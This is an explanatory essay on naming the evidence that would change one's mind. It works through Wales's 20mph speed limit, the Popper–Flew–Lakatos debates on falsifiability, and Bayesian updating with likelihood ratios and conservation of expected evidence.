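# Saying what evidence would change your mind, and how that differs from demanding randomised trials

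## What the question asks, and the terms it uses

The question "What would change your mind?" is about how a person's belief depends on evidence. It rests on the norm that someone who holds a view on a matter of fact should be able to say in advance which observations would change it, and roughly how much. A *stated condition* is an observation or result that someone names, before knowing how it will come out, as one that would change their view. The norm comes partly from the philosophy of science, especially Karl Popper's notion of falsifiability (a claim is falsifiable if some possible observation would contradict it), and partly from the mathematics of probability. Forecasters, teachers of critical thinking and people who run workshops on disagreement all use some version of it. Many people mistake the question for a demand for a particular kind of study, usually a randomised trial.

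The dispute over Wales's 20mph speed limit helps show what counts as an answer. On 17 September 2023 Wales lowered the default limit on most of its residential and busy pedestrian streets from 30mph to 20mph. The length of road with a 20mph limit rose from about 870km to 13,000km (Browning, 2026, *Welsh road casualties fall 35% on 20mph and 30mph roads*). People still disagree about whether the change made anyone safer. The political party Reform wants the limit scrapped and cites 1,361 people killed or seriously injured in 2025 (Peters, 2026, *Reform wants Wales's 20mph limit scrapped*). The Welsh Government's October 2026 press release, *Road collisions and casualties continue to fall*, reports a 35% drop in casualties on 20mph and 30mph roads since the same quarter of 2023.

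In August 2023, three hypothetical neighbours in Swansea all expect the new limit to do nothing for safety. A friend asks each what would change their mind. Megan answers, "If, by the end of 2024, injuries on 20 and 30 mph roads have fallen at least ten percentage points further in Wales than in England, I'd go from 20% to 50% sure that the limit helps." Rhys says, "Show me the evidence." Owen says, "Only a randomised trial."

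Only Megan has answered the question, and the evidence she said would change her mind has since appeared. Senedd Research's *What impact has 20mph had on road safety in Wales?* (2026), an article from the Welsh Parliament's research service, compared police data across Britain. Between the second quarter of 2023 and the end of 2024, casualties on 20mph and 30mph roads fell by 23.8% in Wales and by 5.2% in England. Megan should now move to 50%, as she told her friend she would.

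Rhys has left his friend to guess what sort of evidence he wants, so if his friend brings him the same two percentages, he can reply that they aren't what he meant. Owen has at least named a type of study, but he hasn't said what the trial would have to find or how much it would change his mind. A trial of the Welsh limit was also never likely, since the government had already decided that most 30mph roads would change on the same day. Still, Owen's preference for trials is respectable. Researchers widely regard randomised trials as the best design for estimating what a measure does, as Elvik (2021) acknowledged in *Why are there so few experimental road safety evaluation studies*. But Elvik found only 24 road safety measures that anyone had tested by experiment, 16 of them only once. Someone who held strictly to Owen's standard would have no evidence either way on most of what councils do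 to roads, and so none for Owen's belief that the limit does nothing.

### The parts of a stated condition

Megan's sentence has four parts: a claim, an observation, a direction and size of movement, and a date or place to look.

The claim is that the limit reduces injuries on the streets it affects. Whether the limit is good policy is a separate question, which also depends on journey times, cost and how people feel about driving slowly. A lot of the public argument comes from people swapping one claim for another midway. Reform's 1,361 is a count of deaths and serious injuries, while the government's 35% covers injuries of every severity on two classes of road, so both figures can be correct.

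The observation has to be defined precisely enough that its meaning won't change later. In 2023 the Dyfed-Powys police force moved to a reporting system that grades injuries automatically, and such systems classify more injuries as serious than officers do. In the unadjusted figures, deaths and serious injuries on faster Welsh roads (40mph and above) rose 21.2% by the end of 2024. When Senedd Research used figures adjusted for the new system, the rise fell to 7.4%, and the drop on 20mph and 30mph roads went from 11.0% to 17.4%. Megan avoided this problem, perhaps by luck, by asking about all injuries, whatever their severity.

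She also said what she would compare Wales with, which matters because the estimated effect can depend on how the comparison is made. In January 2002 the speed limit on 18 roads in the Adelaide Hills in Australia dropped from 100 to 80 km/h. Long and Hutchinson, in *Evaluation of the Adelaide Hills speed limit change*, compared the five years before with the five years after. Their estimates of the fall in injury crashes ranged from 3% to 36%, depending on the method. Someone who had said only "I'll believe it if crashes drop by a fifth" could have waited for the results and then chosen a method that met that threshold or one that didn't.

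The next things to state are the direction and size of the change in confidence. Megan's would rise from 20% to 50%. The philosopher Peter Boghossian teaches a version of this. In his *Skeptic* article *What Would it Take to Change Your Mind?*, he suggests asking people to rate their confidence from 1 to 10 and then asking what would lower a 9 to an 8, or even a 6. The change can be small. In *Edge Master Class 2015*, Tetlock (2015) described how forecasters in his tournaments might shift a candidate's chances from 60 to 58 to 57 to 63 as news came in, because most news is minor. Sizes can also help sort conditions by importance. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 21 AI specialists and three forecasters with strong records, and drew out 75 questions whose answers would significantly change the interviewees' views on the risks of AI. Participants then estimated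 how informative each question would be.

Without the last part, a date or a place to look, Megan could always wait one more year. Annie Duke, a former professional poker player who advises on decisions, recommends "kill criteria", which have the same structure but are used to decide when to give up on a project rather than what to believe. Wharton's *It's Not You—It's Your Goals* (2023) gives the example of continuing to develop a product unless it misses set benchmarks within two months.

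Choosing an earlier date means having less data. The Office for Statistics Regulation (OSR), which oversees official figures in the UK, recommends comparing three years of collision data from before the change with three years from after, since weather and traffic can hide the effect of the change in shorter comparisons. Megan's deadline gave her about fifteen months of data, which is a decent reason for her to promise to move only to 50%, and to name a second condition for the government's final evaluation, due in 2029.

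### Three tests of a usable condition

A condition can have all four parts and still be useless.

The evidence you say would change your mind has to be something that could really happen. "If nobody in Wales is hurt on a 20mph road next year" obviously fails, but less obvious conditions can fail too. Hunter, Cleland and colleagues (2022), in *Investigating the impact of a 20 miles per hour speed limit intervention*, followed 76 streets in central Belfast that went to 20mph in 2016. Police recorded 88 injury collisions there in 2015 and 75 in 2019, a 15% fall. If nothing had changed, two yearly counts would still differ by at least that much about three times in ten. To be statistically significant by the usual threshold, the fall would have had to be about 25 collisions, more than a quarter. In an area with 27 collisions a year, like the researchers' matched comparison area, it would have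 had to be nearly half. So a sceptic who asks for "a significant fall in our own town within a year" may have asked for something that wouldn't show up even if the limit worked quite well.

Someone else must also be able to tell whether the condition has been met. *‘Operationalizable’ questions*, a set of guidelines for people proposing research questions, quotes Tetlock's clairvoyance test for this. A question passes if a genuine clairvoyant could look into the future and give a definite answer. "Will the US decline as a world power?" fails, because the clairvoyant would have to ask what counts as decline. "If the streets feel safer" fails the same way. Even "if collisions on 20mph roads go down" is a bad condition in Wales, though it looks precise. Wales now has some fifteen times as many kilometres of 20mph road as before, so collisions on them should rise whatever effect the limit has.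 OSR therefore advises counting collisions on 20mph and 30mph roads together, as Megan did.

The holder must also not have explained the evidence away already. Boghossian had a student who insisted, wrongly, that Barack Obama was a Muslim. When shown pictures of Obama drinking beer, the student immediately said they were photoshopped and put his confidence in that at 9.9 out of 10, so no photograph could have changed his mind. Rhys might similarly explain away a fall in injuries by saying that people must be driving less.

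Unlike the student, Rhys could be right. OSR notes a lack of official data on how much traffic uses roads with different limits. But a worry like his should be part of the condition. Megan's comparison with England accounts for changes in both countries, such as safer cars or more expensive petrol, but not for a drop in traffic only in Wales. If that possibility worries her, she should ask for traffic counts now, as part of the evidence she wants to see.

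### Credence, evidence and the kinds of study

Megan's 20% is her *credence*, which is how confident she is in a claim, expressed as a probability from 0 to 1. *Evidence* for a claim is anything more probable if the claim is true than if it is false, and the ratio between those two probabilities measures its strength. Welsh casualties fell from 584 in the spring quarter of 2023 to 378 in the same quarter of 2026, which is evidence that the limit works. It is weaker evidence than it looks, because casualties might have fallen anyway. Hauer (1988), in *Research on the effect of road safety measures*, reduced the whole field to two questions: how safe is the road with the measure, and how safe would it have been without it? Nobody can observe the answer to the second question, so researchers must estimate it, and their designs differ mainly in how they do so.

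An *observational study* compares people or places as they are, without the researchers deciding who gets the treatment. The Belfast study is one, and so is *Effect of 20 mph speed limits on traffic injuries in Edinburgh, UK* (Kokka, Nightingale and colleagues, 2024). In Edinburgh the yearly casualty rate fell by 43% on streets that changed to 20mph, but it also fell by 33% on streets that stayed at 30mph. The difference is ten percentage points, with a margin of error from zero to 19, so the 43% quoted alone would make the limit look much more effective than it does in this comparison. The rate also fell by 42% on streets that were already 20mph. Perhaps drivers slowed down across the whole city, or something else was affecting Edinburgh's traffic.

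*Confounding* is the distortion that arises when a third factor affects both who gets the treatment and the outcome. Suppose the councils that bring in 20mph limits are the ones that care most about road safety, and they also build crossings and put more wardens outside schools. Injuries will fall further in their areas than elsewhere, and the part of the fall caused by the crossings and wardens will be wrongly attributed to the limit. Comparing Wales with England doesn't rule this out. Researchers can try to compare similar places, as the Edinburgh team did by pairing each zone with one elsewhere in Scotland that had similar deprivation and population density, but they can only match places on things they have measured.

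A *randomised controlled trial*, or RCT, is an experiment that assigns the treatment by chance. If fifty of a hundred towns were chosen by lot to get the new limit, the keen councils should be spread about evenly over both groups, along with every other difference that nobody thought to measure. The groups would then differ systematically only in the limit, which is why Owen wants an RCT.

A *formal model* is a set of exact assumptions, in mathematics or in a program, from which conclusions follow. The Edinburgh researchers also used one, a formula of Elvik's in which injuries change by a fixed proportion for each step up or down in average speed. The proportion is about twice as large for serious and fatal collisions as for the rest. Average speed in the new zones had dropped by only 1.3mph and traffic by about 2%. From those changes, the model predicted that casualties would fall by about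 10%. The measured fall, over and above that in the matched zones, was 20%. The model therefore supported the claim that the limit cuts injuries, but its predicted reduction was too small. Kokka and colleagues suspect an effect on the wider road network that average speeds don't capture.

### Three questions people confuse with it

Someone who says "Prove it" is asking for enough evidence to settle the matter, while someone who asks "What would change your mind?" is asking for less. Evidence that might only raise Megan's confidence from 20% to 30% would still be worth stating. Few questions are ever settled completely. Tetlock put several of the intelligence analysts who judged whether Osama bin Laden was in the compound at Abbottabad in the range of 90 or 95%, and thought that probabilities of 0 or 1 are generally unreasonable.

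The *burden of proof* is a rule about who has to produce evidence and what everyone should assume if nobody does. In Wales, one could argue that the government had to show the limit works before imposing it, or that opponents have to show it fails before it is scrapped. Whoever carries the burden, both sides can be asked what would change their minds. A reader commenting under Boghossian's article objected that asking believers what would undermine their belief teaches them to shift the burden, because they will hear it as "prove me wrong, or I'm entitled to carry on". The reader gave the example of a magical invisible fairy that caused the Big Bang, and asked how anyone could falsify that.

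Asking a believer what evidence would change their mind doesn't shift the burden of proof to the person asking, though some people would probably hear it that way. The question asks the believer to name the evidence, and the person asking has no duty to find it. Someone who believes in a fairy and answers "nothing could change my mind" has not given any support for the fairy's existence.

People asked "What is your argument?" give the reasons they already have, which may not be what would change their minds. Owen may complain that a speed limit means paying for signs and makes the buses late, and still think it useless for safety after his friend has answered both complaints. His friend needs to find a *crux*, a question on which the view depends, so that a different answer would change the view. *Double Crux*, a short entry on the discussion site LessWrong, describes two people who disagree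 about whether a lake is safe to swim in. One believes there are crocodiles in it and the other doesn't, and either would switch sides if persuaded about the crocodiles.

In *Double Crux*, a longer guide to the same technique, Sabien advises people who get nowhere by asking "why?" to try predictions instead, and to say which findings would make them stop believing. Sabien adds that many views don't rest on a single crux. Someone may have eight reasons for a view, any five of which would be enough to support it. No single observation will overturn a belief like that, but each could still lower confidence in it a little, which is another reason to ask how much a finding would change someone's confidence.

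## Popper, Flew and Lakatos on what would make one give up a belief

For much of the twentieth century, philosophers argued about whether people should be able to name an observation that would make them give up a belief altogether, which is a stricter demand than the one Megan's friend made. Karl Popper held that scientists should. The British philosopher Antony Flew made much the same demand of religious believers. Imre Lakatos, a colleague in Popper's department at the London School of Economics, replied that the best scientists in history would have failed to meet this demand.

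### Popper's criterion and his rule of conduct

In *Science*, a lecture about his own work, Popper (1957) traced his ideas to Vienna in 1919. He was helping the psychologist Alfred Adler in clinics for working-class children, and he told Adler about a case that didn't seem to fit Adler's theory of inferiority feelings. Adler explained it at once, without having seen the child. When Popper asked how he could be so sure, Adler cited his "thousandfold experience". Popper replied that this case had presumably made it thousand-and-one-fold.

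Popper came to think that Adler's theory could explain anything anyone did. Suppose one man pushes a child into the water to drown it, and another dies trying to save the child. Adler could say that both men felt inferior, and that the first needed to prove he dared to commit a crime and the second that he dared to attempt the rescue. Freud's theory could explain both men's actions just as easily.

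Einstein's theory of gravity, by contrast, implied that the sun bends starlight, so that stars close to the sun should look slightly out of place. Astronomers can photograph such stars only during an eclipse, and in 1919 Arthur Eddington's expedition did so and found the shift. Popper wrote that if there had definitely been no shift, the observation would simply have refuted the theory. He added in a footnote that older physics could account for about half of the shift, given a certain theory of light. The size of the shift therefore mattered, and someone who had said in 1918 "I'll believe Einstein if the stars move" would have named a fairly weak condition.

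Popper concluded from cases like these that a theory is scientific only if it is falsifiable. Falsifiability is a property of statements. "All swans are white" is falsifiable because a black swan would contradict it, even if the person who says it would never change their mind. Popper didn't think unfalsifiable ideas were meaningless or unimportant. He said some had anticipated later science, and gave the example of Empedocles, an ancient Greek who imagined evolution by trial and error.

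In another footnote to the lecture, Popper says that people must agree which results would refute a theory before an observation can test it. He asks which responses from patients would convince an analyst that psychoanalysis itself, and not just one diagnosis, was wrong, and whether analysts had ever discussed this.

Someone can hold a theory that meets the criterion and still break the rule. Popper thought that Marx had made testable predictions, that these had failed, and that Marx's followers had then reinterpreted both the theory and the evidence to make them agree. He conceded that people can always rescue a theory this way, but thought that doing so lowers its scientific status. In his radio talk *Science and Pseudoscience*, Lakatos (1973) argued that if a theory counts as scientific only when its supporters are prepared to say what would refute it, then Popper had really separated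 scientific from unscientific methods, and the same proposition could be dogma for one person and knowledge for another.

### Flew's gardener

Flew's *Theology & Falsification* first appeared in 1950 and is only a few pages long. In a reprint for its fiftieth anniversary, Flew thought it had some claim to be the most widely read philosophical publication of the second half of the twentieth century. Flew, Hare and Mitchell's *Theology & Falsification* (1971) prints it with two replies.

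Flew's "Theology and Falsification" opens with a story adapted from the philosopher John Wisdom. Two explorers find a clearing in the jungle where flowers grow among the weeds. One says a gardener must tend it, and the other says there is no gardener. They keep watch and see nobody. The believer suggests the gardener is invisible, so they put up an electric fence and patrol with bloodhounds. Nobody shrieks, the wire never moves and the dogs never bark. The believer then says the gardener is also intangible, has no scent and makes no sound. The sceptic asks how such a gardener differs from an imaginary one, or from no gardener at all.

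Flew thought that believers often do the same to their own claims, and he called it "death by a thousand qualifications". In his example, someone says that God loves us as a father loves his children. Then a child is dying of inoperable throat cancer, and his father is frantic, but God gives no obvious sign of concern. The believer explains that God's love is not merely human. Flew asked the other contributors what would have to happen for them to count God's love, or God's existence, as disproved.

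Flew's reason for asking what would count against a belief was that to assert something is to deny its opposite. Whatever would count against an assertion is therefore part of what its opposite means. If nothing would count against it, the speaker hasn't denied anything, and so hasn't asserted anything either. Flew went further than Popper, who allowed that an unfalsifiable theory could still mean something. As Law explains in *Antony Flew on Religious Language*, Flew was saying that religious people made no claims, rather than false ones.

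I think most readers would accept the first steps of Flew's argument, but a later step is weak. Flew works out what a sentence denies by asking what the speaker would accept as counting against it, but speakers can refuse to accept things that do count against it. When Boghossian's student dismissed the photographs, he was still asserting that Obama was a Muslim, and the assertion was false. Boghossian learned a good deal about the student from his answers, but the sentence still had a meaning.

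### Hare's lunatic and Mitchell's Stranger

R. M. Hare, an Oxford moral philosopher, conceded that Flew seemed "completely victorious" on Flew's own ground. He then described a lunatic who is convinced that all dons (university teachers) want to murder him. His friends introduce him to the mildest dons they can find, but he attributes their kindness to cunning. By Flew's test the lunatic asserts nothing, yet he obviously differs from the rest of us about dons. Hare said the lunatic has a *blik*, a word he invented that roughly means an outlook that determines how someone reads the evidence and that no evidence can overturn. He said that sane people have bliks too, and that it is very important to have the right one.

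Hare's other example was his car. He trusted the steering because he had a blik about steel. If he lost that blik, no number of safe journeys or bench tests would restore it, because they could not rule out the steel breaking next time.

But a result can be compatible with a belief and still count against it. A thousand safe journeys don't prove that the steering will hold tomorrow, but they make it more likely, and Hare would presumably stop driving if a mechanic found a crack in the steering rod. It is also hard to see how anyone could tell a right blik from a wrong one if nothing counts for or against either. Hare may have a better case with very general beliefs, such as the belief that things don't all happen by pure chance, because it is difficult to say what would count as evidence against them.

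Basil Mitchell, the other contributor, thought Flew had misdescribed believers. Theologians don't deny that pain counts against the claim that God loves people. They have long worried about this, and they call it the problem of evil.

In Mitchell's story, a partisan in an occupied country meets a stranger one night, and they talk until morning. The Stranger says he commands the resistance and asks the partisan to trust him whatever happens. Later the partisan sometimes sees him helping the resistance and sometimes in police uniform, handing patriots over to the occupiers. Either way the partisan tells his friends, "He is on our side." They ask what the Stranger would have to do for the partisan to admit he was wrong, and the partisan refuses to answer.

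Unlike Hare's lunatic, the partisan started with a reason for his belief, the impression the Stranger made on him. He admits that the arrests count against the belief, but he won't let anything count *decisively* against it. Mitchell thought that anyone who dismissed the arrests as irrelevant would be thoughtless or insane, and that the partisan is reasonable only if he feels the full force of the conflict.

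Flew's paper had run these two things together. Flew asks what believers would regard as counting against their claim, and later what they would regard as a disproof. Someone can have a good answer to one question and none to the other. Flew restated the challenge in *Flew's Response to Hare*, complaining that sophisticated believers tend not to allow that anything conceivable could count against what they say. Mitchell's theologians do allow it, so that charge doesn't fit them.

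Mitchell didn't think "one can say in advance" how long the partisan can hold out before it becomes "just silly". He said it would depend on the impression the Stranger had made and on how the partisan took what happened afterwards. Yet the partisan knew by the next morning how strong that impression was. He could have told his friends then that one arrest would hardly shake him, that ten would worry him a lot, and that he would stop trusting the Stranger if a message known only to the two of them reached the police. That would not have been exact, but his friends, who might be arrested next, would have known roughly what would change his mind.

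Mitchell had another reason for the partisan's silence. The partisan has promised to trust the Stranger and won't put him to the test, just as Christians, in Mitchell's view, may not treat God's love as a provisional hypothesis. This loyalty may justify the partisan in continuing to help the Stranger, but it has no bearing on whether the Stranger is on his side.

### Lakatos and the misbehaving planet

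The best-known demand that people state what would make them give up a belief is in Lakatos's words. In *Criticism and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes*, Lakatos (1968) wrote that intellectual honesty consists in "specifying precisely the conditions under which one is willing to give one's position up". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016) recounts that he had been a Stalinist in Hungary before he fled the country in 1956. He joined Popper's department in 1960.

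In the paper, this is part of a summary of Popper, though out of context it looks like Lakatos's own view. The next sentence says that Marxists and Freudians are dishonest because they refuse to specify such conditions. Lakatos went on to argue that Popper's version of the demand was naive. His main objection was that Newton's followers would have failed it too. In the printed version of his radio talk, he said that some of them would have been "exactly as nonplussed" as some Marxists if asked when they would abandon Newton's theory.

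To show why, Lakatos made up a story in *Falsification and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes*. A physicist living before Einstein uses Newton's laws to calculate the path of a newly discovered small planet, and the planet strays from it. He keeps Newton's laws and suggests that an unknown planet is pulling on this one. He calculates the unknown planet's mass and orbit, but it is too small for any existing telescope to see, so an astronomer applies for a grant to build a bigger one. Three years later the telescope is ready, but the astronomer doesn't find the planet.

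The physicist now suggests that a cloud of cosmic dust is hiding it, and asks for money to send up a satellite. When the satellite finds no cloud, he suggests that a magnetic field may have disturbed its instruments. A second satellite finds no magnetic field. Then either he thinks of another explanation, or everyone forgets the matter and the reports sit unread in old journals.

Newtonians would have celebrated if the planet, the cloud or the field had turned up, but nobody took their absence as a refutation. Lakatos concluded that even a theory as respected as Newton's may rule out no observable event.

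### Why the blame can always go elsewhere

The story works because of a point in logic that philosophers call the Duhem-Quine problem, after the French physicist Pierre Duhem and the American philosopher W. V. Quine. To predict where a planet will be tonight, an astronomer needs more than Newton's laws. She also needs the positions and masses of the planets, and has to assume that the telescope works. Call the laws N, the other assumptions A, and the prediction O.

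- If N and A are both true, then O.
- O turns out to be false.
- Therefore N and A are not both true.

The logic doesn't determine which of them to drop. A physicist who wants to keep N can always change something in A, the *auxiliary assumptions*. Lakatos drew attention to one of these, the assumption that nothing else in the universe is affecting the planet. Nobody can confirm this by observation, because they would have to look everywhere.

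People who blame an auxiliary assumption are sometimes right. Lakatos discusses William Prout's theory that all atoms are made of hydrogen atoms, which implied that every element's atomic weight should be a whole number of hydrogen weights. The chemist Jean Stas measured chlorine at 35.5. This refuted Prout only if purified chlorine was a single uniform substance, but it was a mixture of two kinds of atom, with weights close to 35 and 37, which ordinary chemical purification doesn't separate. A follower of Prout who had promised to give up the theory at the first fractional weight would have dropped an idea that was largely on the right track.

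Astronomers had a similar experience with Copernicus's theory. If the earth goes round the sun, the nearest stars should appear to shift against the more distant ones over the year. No one could detect any shift for nearly three centuries after his book of 1543, but his supporters kept the theory. In 1838 astronomers detected this tiny shift using better telescopes and measuring techniques.

Mercury's case ended differently. The point where its orbit comes closest to the sun moves in a way that Newton's theory couldn't account for, and astronomers knew this for decades without giving up the theory. The fault was in Newton's theory rather than in an unseen body, and Einstein's theory explained the orbit. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lakatos thought the astronomers had been right to keep Newton's theory until then. At the time they had no sure way of telling whether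 they were in Copernicus's situation or a worse one.

Popper's defence was that falsifiability is a matter of logic only. The statement that a brick fell upwards when someone let go of it contradicts Newton's law of gravity, even though any sensible witness would look for a hidden string before abandoning the law. Lakatos would say that the possibility of a string is why the law by itself rules out nothing. I don't think it matters much for the rule of conduct who is right, because someone who knows that an upward-falling brick would contradict Newton's law still hasn't learned when to give the law up.

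### Popper's question put to Popper

Lakatos also asked whether Popper met his own standard. Popper had proposed a *demarcation criterion*, a test that separates science from everything else. In *Popper on demarcation and induction* (Lakatos, 1978), Lakatos asked him, "Under what conditions would you give up your demarcation criterion?" and objected that Popper had never said.

It is awkward to ask what would make someone give up a definition, since no observation can contradict one. Lakatos answered on Popper's behalf. Popper had wanted a definition of science that would include Newton and Einstein and exclude astrology, so he ought to give it up if it clashed with what leading scientists agree about particular achievements. It did clash, because by Popper's rule Newtonians were as dishonest as Freudians. Niels Bohr could also never have published his 1913 paper on the atom, because it was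 inconsistent with the older physics it built on.

Lakatos then took this argument back. He wrote in a note that he didn't hold the test he had just used, and he admitted that his own account of science would fail it too, because no set of human judgments is completely rational. His considered view was that one should give up a definition of science only for a better one, which makes sense of more of what good scientists have done. He had still answered his question, since a better definition would change his mind.

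The same question applies to the norm of saying what would change your mind. A supporter might say, for instance, that they would think less of the norm if people who named such conditions changed their minds no more readily than people who hadn't.

### What survives

Lakatos wanted to replace Popper's rule with a judgment about a theory's record over time. He called a series of theories that share the same central claims a *research programme*. He had no objection to its supporters protecting those claims by adjusting the assumptions around them. He judged the programme by whether the adjustments led to new predictions, some of which came true. Edmond Halley used Newton's theory to predict the return of a comet, which reappeared after both men were dead. Marxists had predicted that the first socialist revolution would come in the most industrialised country. When it came in Russia, they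 explained why, but Lakatos thought they always came up with their explanations after the event. He called a programme like theirs degenerating.

Lakatos refused to say when scientists should abandon a research programme, since programmes may take decades to get going and a degenerating one can recover. He thought it was not dishonest to stick with a degenerating programme, as long as its supporters kept its record public. The trouble is that anybody can go on hoping for a recovery forever.

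Separating working on a theory from being confident in it removes some of the trouble. Lakatos was mostly concerned with which theories scientists may go on developing. A physicist who gives a theory a one in ten chance of being right can sensibly spend years on it, and it is probably good for physics if a few people do. Popper himself wrote, in a remark Lakatos quotes, that sticking to a theory as long as possible has considerable value, because otherwise nobody finds out how strong it is. But none of this is a reason to stay as confident as before while the theory's failures accumulate.

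The physicist in the planet story would have treated finding the hidden planet as a triumph for Newton, but he treats not finding it as no setback at all. He can't reasonably do both. If the telescope was good enough to see the planet, not finding it should have made him at least slightly less sure of Newton's theory, and so should not finding the cloud or the magnetic field.

He could have told the astronomer before she built the telescope, "If there's no planet, I'll be a little less sure of Newton. If I have to invent two more excuses and they fail as well, I'll be a lot less sure. And if someone has a theory that gets this orbit right, and also predicts something surprising that turns out to be true, I'll switch." Something close to his last condition did happen. Einstein's theory accounted for Mercury's orbit, and then Eddington's expedition found the shift in the stars' apparent positions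 that the theory predicted.

So it is reasonable to ask people what would count against their view and how much of it would be enough, but not to ask for one observation that would refute the view whatever else were true. Mitchell granted that something can count against a belief without its holder giving it up. Despite the Duhem-Quine problem, people can still say how much would be enough, provided they also say which auxiliary assumptions they would check first, as Rhys could with his worry about traffic.

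Nobody will think of every explanation beforehand. No follower of Prout could have said, "unless chlorine turns out to be a mixture of two kinds of atom". When an unforeseen explanation comes up, people should be free to revise their conditions, but openly, with the original version still there for others to see. Lakatos's public record would be a good way to do this.

Popper would have disliked talk of being more or less sure. According to Lakatos, he argued in 1934 that the probability of every scientific theory is zero, whatever the evidence, which would leave no confidence for evidence to raise or lower. But his argument was about universal laws, which cover an unlimited number of cases. People can be 20% or 50% sure that the Stranger is on the partisan's side, or that a speed limit reduces injuries in Wales, because these claims are about one man and one country's roads.

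## Stating conditions in probabilities

Megan promised to go from 20% to 50% sure that the speed limit helps if injuries fell at least ten percentage points further in Wales than in England. Those two percentages show how strong she thought that evidence would be. They also limit what she can reasonably conclude if the ten-point gap doesn't appear, though she never mentioned that.

### Odds and likelihood ratios

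The calculation is easiest in odds. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a credence of 20% means odds of 1 to 4, and 50% means 1 to 1. *Bayes' rule*, the formula for changing a credence when evidence comes in, then takes one line:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The *likelihood ratio* is how probable the evidence is if the claim is true, divided by how probable it is if the claim is false. Megan's odds would rise from 1:4 to 1:1, so she was treating the gap as four times as probable if the limit helps as if it doesn't.

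Suppose a fourth neighbour, Carys, is 30% sure that the limit helps. She thinks the gap has an 80% chance of appearing if the limit helps, and a 20% chance if it does nothing, because England might have a bad year anyway. Her likelihood ratio is 0.8 divided by 0.2, which is 4, the same as Megan's. Her odds start at 3 to 7. If the gap appears, they become 12 to 7, a credence of 0.63. If it doesn't appear, the ratio is 0.2 divided by 0.8, or a quarter, and her odds become 3 to 28, a credence of 0.10.

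Evidence that is equally probable whether the claim is true or false has a likelihood ratio of 1 and shouldn't change anyone's confidence in the claim. A study's design matters because it changes these two probabilities, especially the probability of seeing the result if the claim is false.

Rises of the same number of percentage points can take very different amounts of evidence. The British statistician I. J. Good made this point against philosophers who measured support by subtracting the old probability from the new one. In *Weight of Evidence*, he compared a rise from 1/2 to 3/4 with a rise from 3/4 to 1. The first takes a likelihood ratio of 3, but no ratio, however large, is enough for the second.

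### If the evidence doesn't come

Before the figures come out, Carys can work out how likely she is to see the gap. There is a 30% chance that the limit helps, and an 80% chance of the gap if it does, which makes 0.24. There is a 70% chance that it doesn't help, and a 20% chance of the gap if it doesn't, which makes 0.14. Adding these gives a 38% chance that she sees the gap and her credence rises to 0.63, which leaves a 62% chance that it falls to 0.10. The average of the two credences, weighted by their chances, is 0.30, the same as her starting credence.

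That is true whatever the numbers. Write H for the claim, E for the evidence, and P(H | E) for the probability of H given E. Then:

1. P(H) = P(H and E) + P(H and not E)
2. P(H and E) = P(H | E) × P(E), and P(H and not E) = P(H | not E) × P(not E)
3. So P(H) = P(H | E) × P(E) + P(H | not E) × P(not E)

The third line is *conservation of expected evidence*, the rule that your credence today equals the average of the credences you might have after seeing the evidence, weighted by their probability. If your credence is 0.30 and one result would raise it, the absence of that result must lower it, because otherwise the average would be above 0.30.

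So Megan can't say that she'll go up to 50% if the gap appears and stay at 20% if it doesn't. How far she should fall depends on how likely she thought the gap was. If she shares Carys's 80% and 20%, she should fall to about 6%. If she thought the gap had a one in ten chance of appearing, and would still go up to 50% if it did, she should fall only to about 17%. The physicist in Lakatos's story broke this rule three times. He would have celebrated finding his planet, but not finding it didn't lower his confidence.

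Contrary evidence can lower your confidence much more than supporting evidence would raise it. In *The Principle of Redundant Reflection*, Metodiev, Marsman and colleagues (2025) work through a case like that of a coin that has landed heads five times in a row. Someone who started out thinking the coin equally likely to be fair or to have some unknown bias should now be 84% sure it is biased. There is an 80% chance that the next toss is heads, which would raise their confidence to 90%, and a 20% chance that it is tails, which would lower it to 60%. They can expect the next toss to support their view, but their confidence after it will still be 84% on average.

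Mathematicians knew the theorem, as a case of the law of iterated expectations, long before anyone applied it to arguments. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen turned it into a requirement on how people regard their own future opinions. Under his Reflection principle, your credence in a claim, supposing you will be 60% sure of it tomorrow, should be 60% now. It follows that your credence today should be the average of the credences you might have tomorrow.

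The obvious problem is that people can foresee being unreasonable. Van Fraassen (1995) wrote that his critics' examples mostly resembled the story of Ulysses, who knew that the Sirens' song would affect his judgment. If Megan expects a friend to bully her out of her view by Christmas, that is no reason to give it up in August. Spohn (2023), in *A Generalization of the Reflection Principle*, reads van Fraassen's principle as being about learning and other changes for the better, which seems right. A stated condition should describe how people would respond if they were thinking clearly, which may not be how they will respond.

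The theorem's name comes from a LessWrong essay, *Conservation of Expected Evidence* (2007). Its author, Eliezer Yudkowsky, uses the theorem to criticise people who count every result in their favour. His main example comes from Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of condemned witches and wrote about their trials in 1631. A bad life counted as proof of the accused's guilt, and so did a good one, because witches were said to take care to seem virtuous. Fear in prison counted as proof, and so did a lack of fear. If a judge would become surer of her guilt whatever he found out, he should have been that sure before he asked. Nobody noticed the contradiction at a single trial because they heard only one of the two arguments, but Spee heard both.

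A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum objected, in *Conservation of expected evidence*, that Yudkowsky had restated the law of iterated expectations without acknowledging it, and had credited to Bayesian reasoning a result that follows from the axioms of probability alone. The three lines above support the commenter, since they don't use Bayes' rule. But they are about the probability of H *given* E, and we need a further assumption to say that Carys's credence will become that number when she sees E. Without that assumption, Spee's judges could have accepted all three lines as mathematics and carried on as before.

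The theorem also provides a test that doesn't require knowing the truth. If people's starting credence predicts which way they will move, they aren't following the theorem. *Martingale Score* (2025) uses this test to measure how entrenched language models' beliefs are. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (2021) has a related test, based on the fact that a Bayesian's beliefs should, on average, move only as much as their uncertainty falls.

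### From 30% to 90%

Carys might say that she wants to be 90% sure before she defends the limit in public. That means odds of 9 to 1, and she is starting from 3 to 7, so she needs a likelihood ratio of 21. That is a lot to expect from one finding. If the finding had an 80% chance of appearing when the limit helps, it would need a less than 4% chance of appearing when it doesn't.

Several modest findings can have the same effect, because the ratios of independent findings multiply. Suppose the gap between Wales and England has a ratio of 4. Speed cameras show that drivers on the affected streets have slowed down, and she gives that a ratio of 3. Injuries fell after another country introduced a similar limit, and she gives that a ratio of 2. The combined ratio is 24. Her credence rises from 0.30 to 0.63, then 0.84, then 0.91.

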